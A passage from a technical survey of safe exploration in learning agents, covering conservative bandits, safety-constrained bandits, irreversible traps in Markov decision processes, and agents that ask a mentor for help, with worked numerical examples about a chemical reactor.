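Wu and colleagues' cap on cumulative loss requires the agent's total reward after t experiments to be at least (1 − α) · t · r₀, where r₀ is the baseline's average reward and α is the fraction of it that the agent may lose. Reward here means performance on a scale from 0 to 1. The *budget* is the agent's total reward minus this minimum. Each baseline run adds α · r₀ to the budget. Any other run increases the budget if its reward is above (1 − α) · r₀ and reduces it if its reward is below that.

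Suppose the baseline earns 0.8 per run, α is 10%, and an untried setting could earn as little as 0. The minimum then rises by 0.72 with each run. After eight baseline runs the agent has 6.4, so a ninth run that earned nothing would leave it below the minimum of 6.48. After nine baseline runs it has 7.2, which is exactly the minimum for ten runs, so it can first try the new setting on the tenth run.

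What happens next depends on the result. The table counts the rewards the agent actually receives, as Du, Wang and Huang (2021) do in *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems*.

| Reward from the first exploratory run | Total after 10 runs | Baseline runs needed before the next one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.2 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 7.7 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 8.0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 8.2 | 0 |

The agent needs (1 − α)/α baseline runs before its first exploratory run, whatever the baseline's reward. That is 4 runs if α is 20%, 19 if α is 5% and 99 if α is 1%.

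### Exploring only when the worst case is affordable

The algorithm of Wu and colleagues, Conservative UCB, is an optimistic bandit method with a budget check. ("UCB" stands for upper confidence bound.) For each experiment, the agent does the following:

1. It computes an upper and a lower bound on the average reward of every setting, using that setting's own results.
2. It proposes the setting with the highest upper bound, as an ordinary optimistic method would.
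3. It works out its total in the worst case. Baseline runs count as r₀, and every other run, including the proposed one, counts as the current lower bound for its setting.
4. If this worst-case total meets the minimum, the agent runs the proposed setting. Otherwise it runs the baseline.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the bounds are right and the agent's total expected reward never falls below the minimum. This guarantee requires a known worst outcome, which is 0 here. It doesn't require a regularity assumption, because the agent never uses results from one setting to judge another.

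This check is much stricter than counting actual rewards. The simplest interval that Wu and colleagues propose allows for noise with a standard deviation of 1. With δ at 5% and a single new setting whose results average 0.9, the lower bound first rises above zero after 34 runs. The agent needs 306 baseline runs to offset those 34 as if they had earned nothing, even though the new setting is better than the baseline. Wu and colleagues also give a tighter interval and suggest replacing the baseline in step 4 with whichever setting has the highest lower bound. This replacement can only help, but they show that it improves regret by at most a constant factor.

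### What a smaller α costs

Alternatively, the agent can run the baseline until its surplus covers everything a standard bandit method might lose, then switch to that method permanently. If the method could lose up to 500 units of reward over the planned experiments, the agent needs 500/0.08 = 6,250 baseline runs before it tries anything new. Wu and colleagues show that this approach multiplies the regret by roughly 1/(α · r₀).

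Conservative UCB only adds to the regret. With K new settings and T experiments, its regret is at most of the order of

√(K · T · Λ) + K · Λ / (α · r₀)

where Λ is a factor that grows with the logarithm of T. A standard method without a budget also pays the first term. The second term is the price of caution, and it doubles when α is halved.

No algorithm can avoid this price entirely. Wu and colleagues prove that any method that keeps to the minimum must, in some environment, have an expected regret of at least the larger of these two numbers:

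- √(K · T) / 7.2
- K / (51 · α · r₀)

With five new settings, 10,000 experiments and a baseline reward of 0.8, the two numbers both equal about 31 when α is 0.4%. For a larger α, the first number is larger, so the lower bound is no higher than it would be without a budget. For a smaller α, the second number is larger, so the budget raises the lower bound. In practice, the upper and lower bounds are far apart because they differ by constants and by Λ, which is about 64 in this example with the simplest interval and δ at 5%.

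The quality of the baseline matters as much as α. If the baseline is nearly the best setting, the agent loses little by returning to it. Caution reduces total reward most when the baseline is poor and several new settings have similar rewards, because the agent then needs many runs to tell them apart and has to offset those runs with baseline runs that yield little reward.

The theory also assumes that each setting's average reward stays the same from run to run. If rewards can change arbitrarily, the upper bound that Wu and colleagues prove on the penalty rises to the order of 1/(α · r₀)². They do not know whether a better algorithm could avoid this.

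*Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026) reports the same pattern for agents that learn by comparing pairs of options. In 10,000 rounds on each of 50 simulated problems, the versions with a budget never broke the limit, while the versions without one usually did. For one of the two algorithms, caution reduced performance most when α was small and there were many options. When α was 5% or more, the cautious version did at least as well as the ordinary one.

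### Sharing evidence between settings

An agent cannot handle thousands of options if it learns about each one separately. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) describes each option by d numbers, called features, and assumes that its expected reward is a weighted sum of them. The weights are unknown but the same for every option, so the agent learns something about all the options from each result. The features can include context, such as the temperature of the cooling water.

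The agent keeps a set of all weights consistent with its data. It proposes the option that looks best under the most favorable weights in this set, then checks its total under the least favorable ones. If the total still meets the minimum, the agent goes ahead.

Because results carry over between options, the agent stops needing the baseline after a limited number of runs, however long it continues. Ignoring logarithms, the proof limits the number of baseline runs to the order of

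d² / (α · r · (α · r + gap))

where r is the lowest reward the baseline ever earns and the gap is the smallest difference between the baseline and the best option. If the gap is large, halving α roughly doubles this number. If the gap is zero, it quadruples.

Like SafeOpt's, the formula isn't useful for planning. With four features, α at 10%, a baseline reward of 0.8, a gap of 0.1 and ordinary values for the other terms, it allows more than 60 million baseline runs. In simulations with four features and 100 options, the cautious agent performed nearly as well as the unconstrained one within 40,000 rounds. The cautious agent never broke the limit, while the unconstrained agent broke it in a significant share of the first 1,000 rounds.

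Kazerouni and colleagues also warn against relying on old records. Years of baseline data may give an excellent estimate of the baseline's reward but little information about the weights that determine the reward of other actions. For example, records from a factory that has always run its reactor at the same feed rate show what that rate produces, but not how output changes with the rate.

### Making any learning method cautious

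Du and colleagues separate the budget from the learning, so their procedure works with any standard bandit algorithm. Before each experiment, the agent checks whether it would still meet the minimum if the next run earned nothing. If so, the standard algorithm picks the setting. Otherwise, the agent runs the baseline and pauses the standard algorithm.

Du and colleagues prove that this adds only a fixed amount of regret, however many experiments are run. The procedure also protects the rewards actually received, with certainty, whereas Conservative UCB protects expected rewards with high probability. They give the example of a start-up in debt, which cannot accept even a small chance of falling short. However, the procedure requires knowing the lowest reward a run can give, and the baseline's reward must be constant or stay within a known range.

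All these methods delay the first exploratory run. *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (2026) lets people grant the agent a reserve at the start, which is a fixed amount it may lose. In the example above, a reserve of 0.72 would let the agent explore on its first run. The reserve does not make the statistics more certain. Old experiments improve the agent's estimates but add nothing to the budget. The guarantee covers average rewards, so bad luck can still take the actual total below the limit.

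A fixed percentage also lets the total loss grow with the number of runs. At an α of 10%, an agent may lose 800 units against the baseline over 10,000 runs. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) describes an agent that keeps its expected loss against the baseline to the order of the logarithm of the number of runs, or about 9 for 10,000 runs, ignoring constants. The agent mixes the baseline with a learning algorithm and gives the algorithm more weight only after it has built up an estimated advantage.

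This works only if the baseline already uses every component that the agent might want to combine. For example, suppose a laboratory alternates between a recipe with ingredients A and B and one with B and C. It can estimate how A and C would perform together, provided it can measure each ingredient's contribution and the contributions are additive. A laboratory with one fixed recipe does not meet the condition. Hu and colleagues show that without this condition, keeping the loss so low can force the agent's regret against the best option to grow at least as fast as T/log T, which is almost in proportion to T, the number of experiments.

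### Limits that bind in every experiment

With a cumulative budget, the agent can make one very bad run as long as it has saved enough. *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Khezeli and Bitar, 2020) uses a stricter rule, under which the expected reward of every run must stay above a fixed level slightly below the baseline's. An agent that meets this rule also meets the cumulative one, provided its chances of error add up to no more than δ.

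To explore under this rule, the agent moves part of the way from the baseline toward an untried setting. In the reactor, a tenth of the way from a feed rate of 10 to one of 20 is 11. If reward is linear in the settings, a step of this size earns nine tenths of the baseline's reward plus a tenth of the untried setting's. With a baseline of 0.8 and a worst case of 0, that is at least 0.72. So the agent can make a small change on its first run, whereas under the cumulative rule it must wait nine runs and can then try the new setting at full strength. As the agent learns, it can take larger steps. Regret grows roughly as √T, which is also the best possible rate without a safety limit.

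A minimum reward is easier to handle than a separate limit on something harmful, such as temperature. The best setting always earns at least as much as the baseline, so a minimum reward never rules it out. With a separate limit, the agent may be unable to show that the best setting is safe. Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh (2020), in *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*, identify this uncertainty about safety as the source of the extra difficulty.

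### Safe-LUCB and the cost of an uncertain boundary

Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019), in *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, study the harder case. One of their examples is an electricity company that tries to shift customers' demand to reduce costs without overloading the grid. They assume that the cost of a setting is a sum of its features with unknown weights, and that the quantity under the limit is another weighted sum, whose weights can be calculated from the first set. The agent measures only the cost, but once it knows the weights it can calculate the quantity under the limit.

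Their algorithm, Safe-LUCB, has two phases:

1. The agent runs random settings from a small region that is safe for any weights up to a known size.
2. It keeps a set of the weights that are consistent with its data and allows only settings that are safe under all of them. From these it runs the one that looks best under the most favorable weights.

The random phase lets the agent learn where the safety limit lies. In one simulation, regret grew considerably faster without this phase.

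The right length for this phase depends on the *slack*, which is how far the best safe setting lies inside the limit. If the agent knows the slack is positive, the number of random runs it needs grows only with the logarithm of T. After those runs, it can certify the best setting, and its total regret grows roughly as √T. But the number of random runs is also proportional to 1/slack², so halving the slack makes the phase four times as long.

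If the slack is zero or unknown, no reasonable number of random runs is sure to bring the best setting into the certified set. After m random runs, the agent's uncertainty about the boundary costs it about 1/√m on each later run. The total cost is therefore about

m + T/√m

if we ignore constants. The two parts are equal when m is T^(2/3), so the regret grows at that rate. For 10,000 experiments, √T is 100 and T^(2/3) is 464. For a million, they are 1,000 and 10,000.

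Zero slack is common in practice. The reactor's output and temperature both rise with the feed rate, so the best safe rate is the one that reaches exactly 90 °C. There is slack only if something else, such as the pump's maximum speed, limits the feed rate before the reactor reaches 90 °C.

The paper also tries a version that estimates the slack during the first phase and stops early if it can. This version did better in simulations, but the paper does not prove a better rate. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2020) extends the two phases to nonlinear functions. The agent measures the safety margin directly, and its regret is relative to the best setting with at least a small chosen margin. This guarantees some slack but gives up any settings closer to the limit.

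### What later bounds show about the starting point

The 2019 paper left open whether T^(2/3) could be improved when the slack is zero. In a related problem, where the agent measures the limited quantity after every run, later methods achieve √T. They also need to know from the start a setting that stays within the limit by some margin. *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (2024) calls this knowledge "absolutely necessary" because the limit applies from the first round.

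Gangrade and Saligrama (2025), in *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling*, compare the known results for linear problems. If the agent has a known safe setting, it can avoid all violations, and its regret is of the order of √T times

1 + (performance gap of the safe setting) / (safety margin of the safe setting)

The gap is how much worse the safe setting performs than the best one. This formula can favor a starting point that performs worse. For example, if performance and margin are both on scales from 0 to 1, a known recipe with a gap of 0.1 and a margin of 0.05 has a factor of 3. A second known recipe performs much worse, with a gap of 0.4, but its margin is also 0.4, so its factor is only 2. The bound is better for the second recipe because the agent can make larger changes from it without breaking the limit.

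Without a known safe setting, some harm is unavoidable. Gangrade and Saligrama cite a proof that either the regret or the total violation must then grow at least as fast as √T. Their main contribution is faster methods that need only standard linear optimization. Earlier methods that allow a small total violation required calculations that quickly become infeasible as problems grow.

Genalti, Stradi and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Dependent Regret Bounds for Constrained MABs*, prove that the safe starting point imposes a real cost. When performance can change arbitrarily but the safety limits are stable, no algorithm can guarantee a regret below the order of

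(gap / margin) · √T

where the gap and margin are again those of the known safe strategy. With 10,000 experiments and a gap of 0.3, this is about 300 if the margin is 0.1 and 3,000 if it is 0.01, ignoring constants. Their own algorithm comes close to this limit. If the safety limits can also change arbitrarily, an older theorem that they cite shows that no algorithm can keep both regret and violations low.

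An agent can count as "safe in every round" and still run dangerous experiments. Genalti and colleagues let the agent choose a setting at random and count the limit as met if the average cost over that random choice is low enough. Suppose the limit is 0.1, a safe setting has a cost of 0.02, and a dangerous one has a cost of 1. An agent that picks the dangerous setting 8% of the time has an average cost of 0.098, so it meets the limit in every round but runs the dangerous setting about once in every 12 experiments. *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* (2020) also mixes a safe action with a riskier policy, and *Eluder-Dimension-Free Regret for Stage-Wise Constrained Contextual Bandits via Offline Regression* (2025) extends such mixtures to more general models. These methods suit costs that average out, such as energy use. Khezeli and Bitar instead blend the settings themselves, so the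 agent runs one intermediate experiment.

### Finding the best setting instead of earning along the way

Regret depends on the reward an agent collects while it learns. That reward matters for a website or a production line, but a research laboratory usually wants to find the best setting, a goal statisticians call *best-arm identification*.

A method with low regret also finds good settings. If the agent recommends one of its past settings at random, the expected shortfall is the average regret per experiment. After 10,000 experiments, that is about 0.01 when regret grows as √T and 0.046 when it grows as T^(2/3), again ignoring constants. But such an agent spends most of its later runs repeating the setting it already estimates to be best, while an agent meant only to identify the best setting would use those runs to compare the closest contenders.

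These comparisons can take many runs without using any of the budget. Suppose again that the baseline earns 0.8 and α is 10%. If a new setting earns 0.5 on average, the chance that it looks better than the baseline after 17 runs is less than 5%. Those runs use 3.7 units of budget, which takes 47 baseline runs to save. A setting that earns 0.75 needs about 600 runs for the same confidence, but it adds to the budget because it earns more than the required 0.72 per run. Wu and colleagues point out that, in practice, identifying the best of several similar options may take too long, and it is hard to know when to stop.

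According to Gangrade and Saligrama, most work on finding the best option under safety constraints allows some violations during the search. The exceptions they list are SafeOpt and an earlier version of the information-based method of Bottero and colleagues, both designed to keep every experiment safe. A laboratory therefore has to check whether a method's safety guarantee covers every experiment or only the setting it finally recommends.

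Conservative bandits have another weakness in research. A factory that runs nine more hours at its usual feed rate gets nine more hours of product, but a laboratory gains almost nothing from repeating a known experiment nine times. If the baseline reward r₀ is close to zero, the reward lost to caution, which is proportional to 1/(α · r₀), becomes very large. A fixed reserve makes more sense in that case. People could let the agent ruin up to 50 filters or waste up to 1,000 hours of computing time without first requiring it to repeat known experiments.

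### When good results can pay for harm

A harm budget lets good results offset harm. This is reasonable when both are the same kind of thing and affect the same people. For example, a company that loses two hours of production on Tuesday and gains three on Wednesday is better off.

The same arithmetic gives absurd results for severe harm. In the small reactor, the baseline makes 40 grams an hour, so with α at 10% each hour adds 4 grams to the budget. If a ruptured vessel counts as a loss of 10,000 grams, the budget covers one after 2,509 hours, or about 105 days. The rule would then allow an experiment that was certain to rupture the vessel, and it would allow more damage the longer the agent had worked without an accident.

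Assigning a rupture a harm value high enough to prevent the accident would also stop exploration. At 10 million grams, the agent would have to save its budget for 285 years to cover one rupture. Because the budget check assumes the worst about untried settings, it would block even harmless experiments for as long as a rupture remained possible.

Gangrade and Saligrama object to "banking" safety for a related reason. If a method limits only the total violation, staying well within the safety limit in early runs can offset exceeding it later. They instead count every violation in full, no matter how careful the other runs were.

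Injuries also raise a moral objection, because the people who benefit are usually not the people who are hurt. Faster recovery for a hundred patients does not compensate one who is injured. Khezeli and Bitar call it "clearly unethical" to give a treatment that may make a patient worse, and propose their limit on each round as a way to use bandit methods in clinical trials. Cancer trials accept severe side effects, but they also limit the risk at each dose.

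Even a limit on each round fails to protect people if it applies only to the average result. For example, a feed rate might make 60 grams an hour but have a one in 1,000 chance each hour of rupturing the vessel. Its expected value is about 50 grams, well above the minimum of 36, so the limit allows the agent to use it every hour. Running around the clock, the agent would rupture a vessel about every six weeks.

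The reactor therefore needs two separate controls. The agent should first use the temperature margin to certify which feed rates cannot overheat the vessel. How much product a rate yields should not affect whether it is certified. The agent can then use a budget to choose among the certified rates, where the worst outcome is an hour without product.

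## Why exploration alone fails when harm is irreversible

A harm budget works only if the agent can return to its baseline after a failure. If an experiment ruptures the only reactor, the agent can no longer run the baseline. Researchers have proved that when harm is irreversible, exploration alone cannot be both safe and certain to find the best option.

### Traps and ergodicity

SafeOpt and the bandit methods mostly assume that running one experiment does not change which experiments are possible later. Researchers describe lasting effects with a *Markov decision process*, in which the system is always in some *state*. Each action earns a reward and leads to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A reactor's state might include its temperature, the amount of unreacted liquid and the condition of the vessel. A *policy* is a rule for choosing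 actions.

A *trap* is a state from which no later action can recover what was lost. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a minimal example. In one environment, action a earns a reward of 1 at every step, while action b leads to a state that earns 0 forever. In a second environment, the two actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in has at least a 50% chance of choosing the fatal action first in one of them. Its expected regret in that environment is about 500 or more over 1,000 steps and grows in proportion to the number of steps.

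An environment is *ergodic* if an agent can get from any state to any other by following a suitable policy. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) informally describe this as "any mistake can be forgiven eventually." They point out that most physical systems are not ergodic and would break before an agent had explored them properly. For example, a robot helicopter learning to fly cannot repair itself after a crash.

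"Ergodic" also has a statistical sense. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, call rewards ergodic if one agent's average over a very long run equals the average over many agents at a single moment. Their example is a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but has a 1% chance of destroying the robot, and a safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route earns about 89 points per trip on average, and the safe one earns 80. But a destroyed robot makes no more deliveries, so over 23 or more trips the safe route has the higher expected total.

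### How standard guarantees assume traps away

Many regret bounds in reinforcement learning depend on the *diameter* of the environment. The diameter is the expected time the fastest policy takes to get from one state to another, for the pair of states where this time is longest. If the slowest recovery in a laboratory is a 50-hour cleaning of the reactor, the diameter is at least 50 hours. If a rupture is possible, no policy can undo it, so the diameter is infinite and these bounds are useless.

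According to *Oracle-Efficient Regret Minimization in Factored MDPs with Unknown Structure* (2020), a useful regret bound is impossible without some restriction on how the states connect. Most work assumes a finite diameter, and *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) still does. *REGAL* (2012) relaxes this assumption to allow states that the agent eventually leaves for good whatever it does, but it still rules out environments with traps that a careful agent would avoid.

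Another approach divides learning into episodes and resets the system after each one. This is reasonable in a simulation, but nobody can undo a ruptured vessel or a data leak. Some papers get a similar effect by redefining regret to compare the agent only with the best it could still do after its own past mistakes. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) observe in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that an agent in a permanent trap counts as successful under this definition, because every remaining action is equally bad. Kosoy adds that algorithms built to have low regret of this kind in sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

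### Why an agent that becomes optimal everywhere must try everything

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies a much weaker goal than low regret. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a policy's *value* is a weighted average of its expected future rewards, with distant rewards counting less. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment a computer program could simulate, the gap between its value and the best value available from its current position shrinks to zero with probability 1.

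An agent can meet this goal even after falling into a trap, because the best value available inside the trap is also low. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) criticizes the goal for giving the agent no reason to avoid traps, and notes that the agent has to explore every trap in case one contains "hidden treasure".

Cohen and colleagues prove that for such an agent, any event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. An event is inaccessible if, after some time, there are no more recurring, recognizable situations in which the agent could cause it with at least some fixed probability. For example, the agent eventually either is destroyed or loses the ability to cause its own destruction. The same is true of a leak of private data or the rupture of a reactor.

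The main step is to show that the agent must try everything infinitely often. Suppose running the reactor at full feed rate is always possible and has a 1% chance of rupturing the vessel. The argument is by contradiction:

1. Suppose a strongly asymptotically optimal agent tries the full feed rate exactly ten times and then never again.
2. Imagine a second environment that behaves exactly like the real one until the eleventh try and then gives the maximum reward forever.
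3. A computer program could simulate this second environment, so the agent must become optimal there too.
4. The agent never makes the eleventh try, so its observations and its behavior are the same in both environments.
5. In the second environment, one more try would always have brought maximum reward forever. The agent's value stays below that, so the gap never closes and the agent is not asymptotically optimal after all.

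The same argument works for any finite number of tries, and the paper extends it from single actions to sequences of any length. If each try has a probability of at least ε of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving n tries is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows.

Step 5 uses the *No Heaven* assumption that no course of action in the real environment has a value that approaches the maximum. An agent that received nearly perfect rewards forever would have nothing to gain from another try. The assumption allows occasional perfect rewards, so it is easy to accept for a laboratory, where some experiments will always disappoint.

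The paper names three known asymptotically optimal agents. The Thompson sampling agent picks a possible environment at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and acts for a while as if that environment were real. BayesExp explores whenever it expects to learn more than a threshold amount, which falls over time. Inq explores with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn. All three try everything infinitely often even if the No Heaven assumption is false. Thompson sampling and BayesExp are optimal only in a weaker sense, in which the gap between their performance and the best possible shrinks to zero on average over time. For agents of this kind, the paper proves a slightly weaker theorem, under which a dangerous event either happens or stops being available in a fixed share of all steps.

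One of the paper's authors wondered as a child whether jumping from high enough would let him fly. He thought it unlikely and never tested it, so he could never be sure he was not missing out, whereas an asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out.

### A Bayesian agent that stops exploring

An agent can avoid this outcome by giving up the guarantee. A *Bayesian agent* assigns probabilities to the possible environments, updates them as results come in, and chooses the plan with the highest expected value. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which such an agent has good reason to stop exploring.

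A familiar action always earns 0.5. A new action earns 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. Before it begins, the agent assigns a 50% chance that the new action never works, a 25% chance that it works from the start, and the remaining 25% to later starting dates. Each step counts for 10% less than the one before. If the agent tries the new action once at the start, and goes back to the familiar one if it fails, its expected value is

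0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875

This is better than the 0.5 it would get by never trying, so it should explore. But suppose it tries the new action at step 100 and it fails. That rules out every starting date up to step 100, and the chance that the action never works rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most

(102/103) × 0.9 × 0.5 + 1/103 ≈ 0.455

The agent should therefore always use the familiar action. If the new action starts to work later, the agent will never find out, and it will earn half of what it could have.

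A Bayesian agent is only as cautious as its beliefs and discounting make it. Suppose that a quarter of failed first tries in the example now destroy the agent. The expected value of trying is then 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.45 ≈ 0.503, compared with 0.5 for not trying, so the agent would accept a 19% chance of destruction for an expected gain of about 0.003. The agent's decision to stop exploring is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the earlier experiments were safe.

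### Why treating similar situations alike is not enough

The environment imagined in the proof is strange because the first ten tries give no hint of the eleventh's result. But Plaut and colleagues show that even if we assume some regularity and let the agent ask a mentor for advice, the problem remains unless the agent asks very often.

Here x is a situation that the agent faces instead of a setting that it chooses. Let μ(x, a) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe if the agent takes action a in situation x, and let m(x) be the mentor's action there. *Local generalization* is the assumption that advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one:

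|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · |x − x′|

Regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over all T experiments minus the agent's chance. The theorem shows that if an agent asks for help in a share of experiments that falls toward zero as T grows, its worst-case regret approaches 1. In that worst case, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided, even if the agent knows L and every future situation in advance.

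To prove this, the paper places the situations on a line from 0 to 1 and divides the line into equal sections. In each section, a coin flip decides which of two actions is perfectly safe. The risk of the other action is zero at the edges of the section and rises to a peak in the middle, as steeply as L allows. Because both actions are safe at every edge, the safe action can switch from one section to the next without violating local generalization. The agent therefore learns nothing about one section from advice about another, and it can only guess in sections where it has not asked for advice.

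The proof uses many more sections than requests for help, but many fewer than experiments. With too few sections, the agent could ask about all of them. Too many would make each section so narrow that the wrong action carries little risk. For example, with a million sections, a million experiments and L = 1, that risk is at most one in two million per experiment, so even an agent that was wrong every time would have a 61% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

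For example, suppose the agent asks for help 100 times in a million experiments, and there are 10,000 sections. At least 9,900 sections are left without advice, so the agent takes the wrong action in about 495,000 experiments. Although the average risk of catastrophe from a wrong action is only one in 40,000, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is about one in 240,000, while the mentor is certain to avoid it.

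The construction works only if the mentor's behavior has no simple pattern. The *VC dimension* of a set of rules is the largest number of situations for which the rules can produce every possible combination of answers. If the mentor uses one action below some threshold and the other above it, the dimension is 1. If the mentor's choice is independent in each of 10,000 sections, the dimension is 10,000, and it grows as the program gets longer. An agent can learn the mentor's rule with relatively few requests to the mentor if the dimension has a fixed limit and the situations are not too concentrated.

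### Keeping a way back

Another partial solution is for the agent to take only actions from which it can probably return. Suppose that at a feed rate of 14, the reactor stays below 90 °C but a permanent deposit forms on the cooling jacket. A method that checks only the temperature could certify this run as safe. But the deposit weakens the cooling, so even the old baseline rate may now overheat the reactor.

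Moldovan and Abbeel require that if someone recalls the agent at an unknown time, it can get back to its home state with at least a chosen probability, such as 98%. They show why three simpler rules are not sufficient:

- A list of safe actions is not enough, because an action can be acceptable a few times and dangerous if the agent repeats it indefinitely.
- It is not enough that a way back exists. If one of two chemicals would stop a runaway reaction and the other would speed it up, the agent also has to know which is which.
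- Planning with the average of all the environments that the agent considers possible is not enough either, because the average can hide the risk of getting stuck.

*Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) proves a related result, that a planner using only average predictions can receive the same prediction in a safe environment and a dangerous one, and so make the same choice in both. Suppose an agent has 100 steps to reach a goal and can take either a 20-step crossing or a 24-step detour. The crossing is safe in one environment but has a 10% chance of trapping the agent permanently in the other. If the planner chooses the detour, it wastes 4 steps in the safe environment. If it chooses the crossing, the risk of being trapped adds an average of 8 steps in the dangerous environment, where the detour would have added only 4.

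Determining whether any policy meets the return requirement is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter requirement that a computer can check quickly. The agent plans with the average environment but subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. The resulting policy is still safe if the agent's beliefs are right, but the agent may reject other safe policies.

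In a test of the method, a simulated rover explored 2 square kilometers of Mars for 15,000 steps. The rover could go down steep slopes but not back up them. The table shows how much the rover reduced its uncertainty about the terrain, measured as entropy.

| Required chance of being able to return | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| No requirement | 3,214 |
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |

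Without a required minimum chance of getting home, the rover soon got stuck in a crater and learned less than any of the cautious rovers. Some caution can therefore make exploration more productive if a trap would end it. Lower minimums allowed more exploration, but with a 70% minimum the rover accepted up to a 30% chance of not getting home. A 100% minimum was impossible to meet.

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause introduced SafeMDP in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016). It combines SafeOpt's certification rule with return paths. As in their later method GoOSE, the agent may visit a state only if it can get there and back through safe states. They prove that, with high probability, the agent avoids every unsafe state and explores the whole region that meets this condition, to a chosen accuracy, in a finite number of measurements.

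In a simulation of a much smaller area at the same location on Mars, SafeMDP, which checks both slopes and return paths, explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area. A version without the return-path check quickly got stuck, and one without the slope check drove over the rim of a crater and attempted an unsafe move. As in the drone experiments with SafeOpt, the researchers used a constant multiplier for the confidence intervals instead of the theorem's value.

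Both methods need a good deal of prior knowledge. SafeMDP needs a safe starting set whose states the agent can move between, a correct Lipschitz constant, a bound on the RKHS norm and an exact model of where each action leads. Moldovan and Abbeel's method allows uncertainty about where actions lead, but the agent needs beliefs that connect one state with another, so that it can learn about a crater before driving into it. A rover can see the ground ahead, but a reactor agent may have no comparable way to learn in advance whether a deposit will be permanent.

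People also have to decide what counts as returning to an earlier state. A laboratory never returns to exactly the same state, because every experiment uses up chemicals and time. A more practical requirement is that the agent can still run the baseline safely. This requirement covers damage to the laboratory but not harm outside it. For example, restoring a computer from a backup doesn't make the data it leaked private again.

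### What the results mean for a finite research program

The theorem of Cohen and colleagues sets no deadline for exploration. An agent could repeat its baseline for the first million experiments, explore only after that, and still be asymptotically optimal. So the theorem does not imply any particular accident rate for a program of 10,000 experiments. A guarantee that an agent will eventually become optimal is also of little use to a laboratory that will close in five years.

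A chemist could also object that no real reactor gives perfect results forever after its eleventh overheating. This is a good objection, because the proof no longer works if the agent can rule out such environments from the start. SafeOpt avoids the problem this way, with a regularity assumption that excludes most conceivable reactors. But the agent's safety then depends on whether that assumption is correct.

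The theorem's alternative to destruction may also be exactly what a laboratory wants. Cohen and colleagues call an agent "incapacitated" if it can no longer reach destruction, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of ability for that to be true. They accept that the word does not suit a chess program, which could never destroy itself. A reactor with a pump too weak to overheat it is more like the chess program. The agent can repeatedly try every feed rate the pump can deliver, and the laboratory loses only the rates it can't.

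The result of Plaut and colleagues is more informative about finite programs, because its construction gives a chance of catastrophe for a program of any length. With 1,000 experiments, 100 requests for help, 200 sections and L = 1, that chance is about 27%. However, this is a worst case in which coin flips determine which actions are safe, and real laboratories are more orderly. The agent in the theorem also cannot measure how close it came to harm, so the result is more relevant to harms with no warning signal, such as a leak that nobody notices until the data is public, than to overheating in a reactor with a thermometer.

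Recent simulations suggest that traps are a problem in practice, not only in the worst case. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) trained a robot arm to move objects around a table without anyone resetting it. As the goals moved closer to the edge, the share of test runs that ended with an object permanently out of reach rose from 10% to 95%. With resets during training, the share was zero. It was also zero without resets when a shelf below the edge caught the objects, although just as many fell. This is strong evidence that the failures happened because the falls were permanent, not because the task was difficult.

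In a simpler navigation task, methods designed for safety or for learning without resets also got trapped more often as the trap grew. One method that plans with a learned model of its environment got trapped in some of its exploratory runs, but its final policy always crossed the dangerous area fast enough to avoid capture. Those early failures were harmless in simulation, but a laboratory with only one reactor would have lost the reactor before it could use the final policy.

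Shaik and Venkataraman also explain why an agent may not recognize a trap from data alone. One existing method learns which changes are reversible by guessing whether a recording is playing forward or backward. But a recording of an object lying on the floor out of reach looks the same in both directions, as does a recording of an object resting safely on the table, so the method may not distinguish the two.

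Given these results, a laboratory can make the worst outcomes physically impossible, do the risky learning in an environment that can actually be reset, or give the agent reliable knowledge before it starts. Cohen and colleagues instead give up optimality as the goal. Their agent leaves exploration to a mentor and aims only to do at least as well as the mentor.

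## Asking for help before unfamiliar experiments

An agent that can ask a mentor, either a person or an existing system that people trust, can learn about some dangers without encountering them. Asking before every experiment would be safest but would save nobody any time, while an agent that rarely asks is unsafe in the worst case. Several methods determine when an agent should ask, each with a proof that depends on its own assumptions.

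### Asking when no similar case has the same answer

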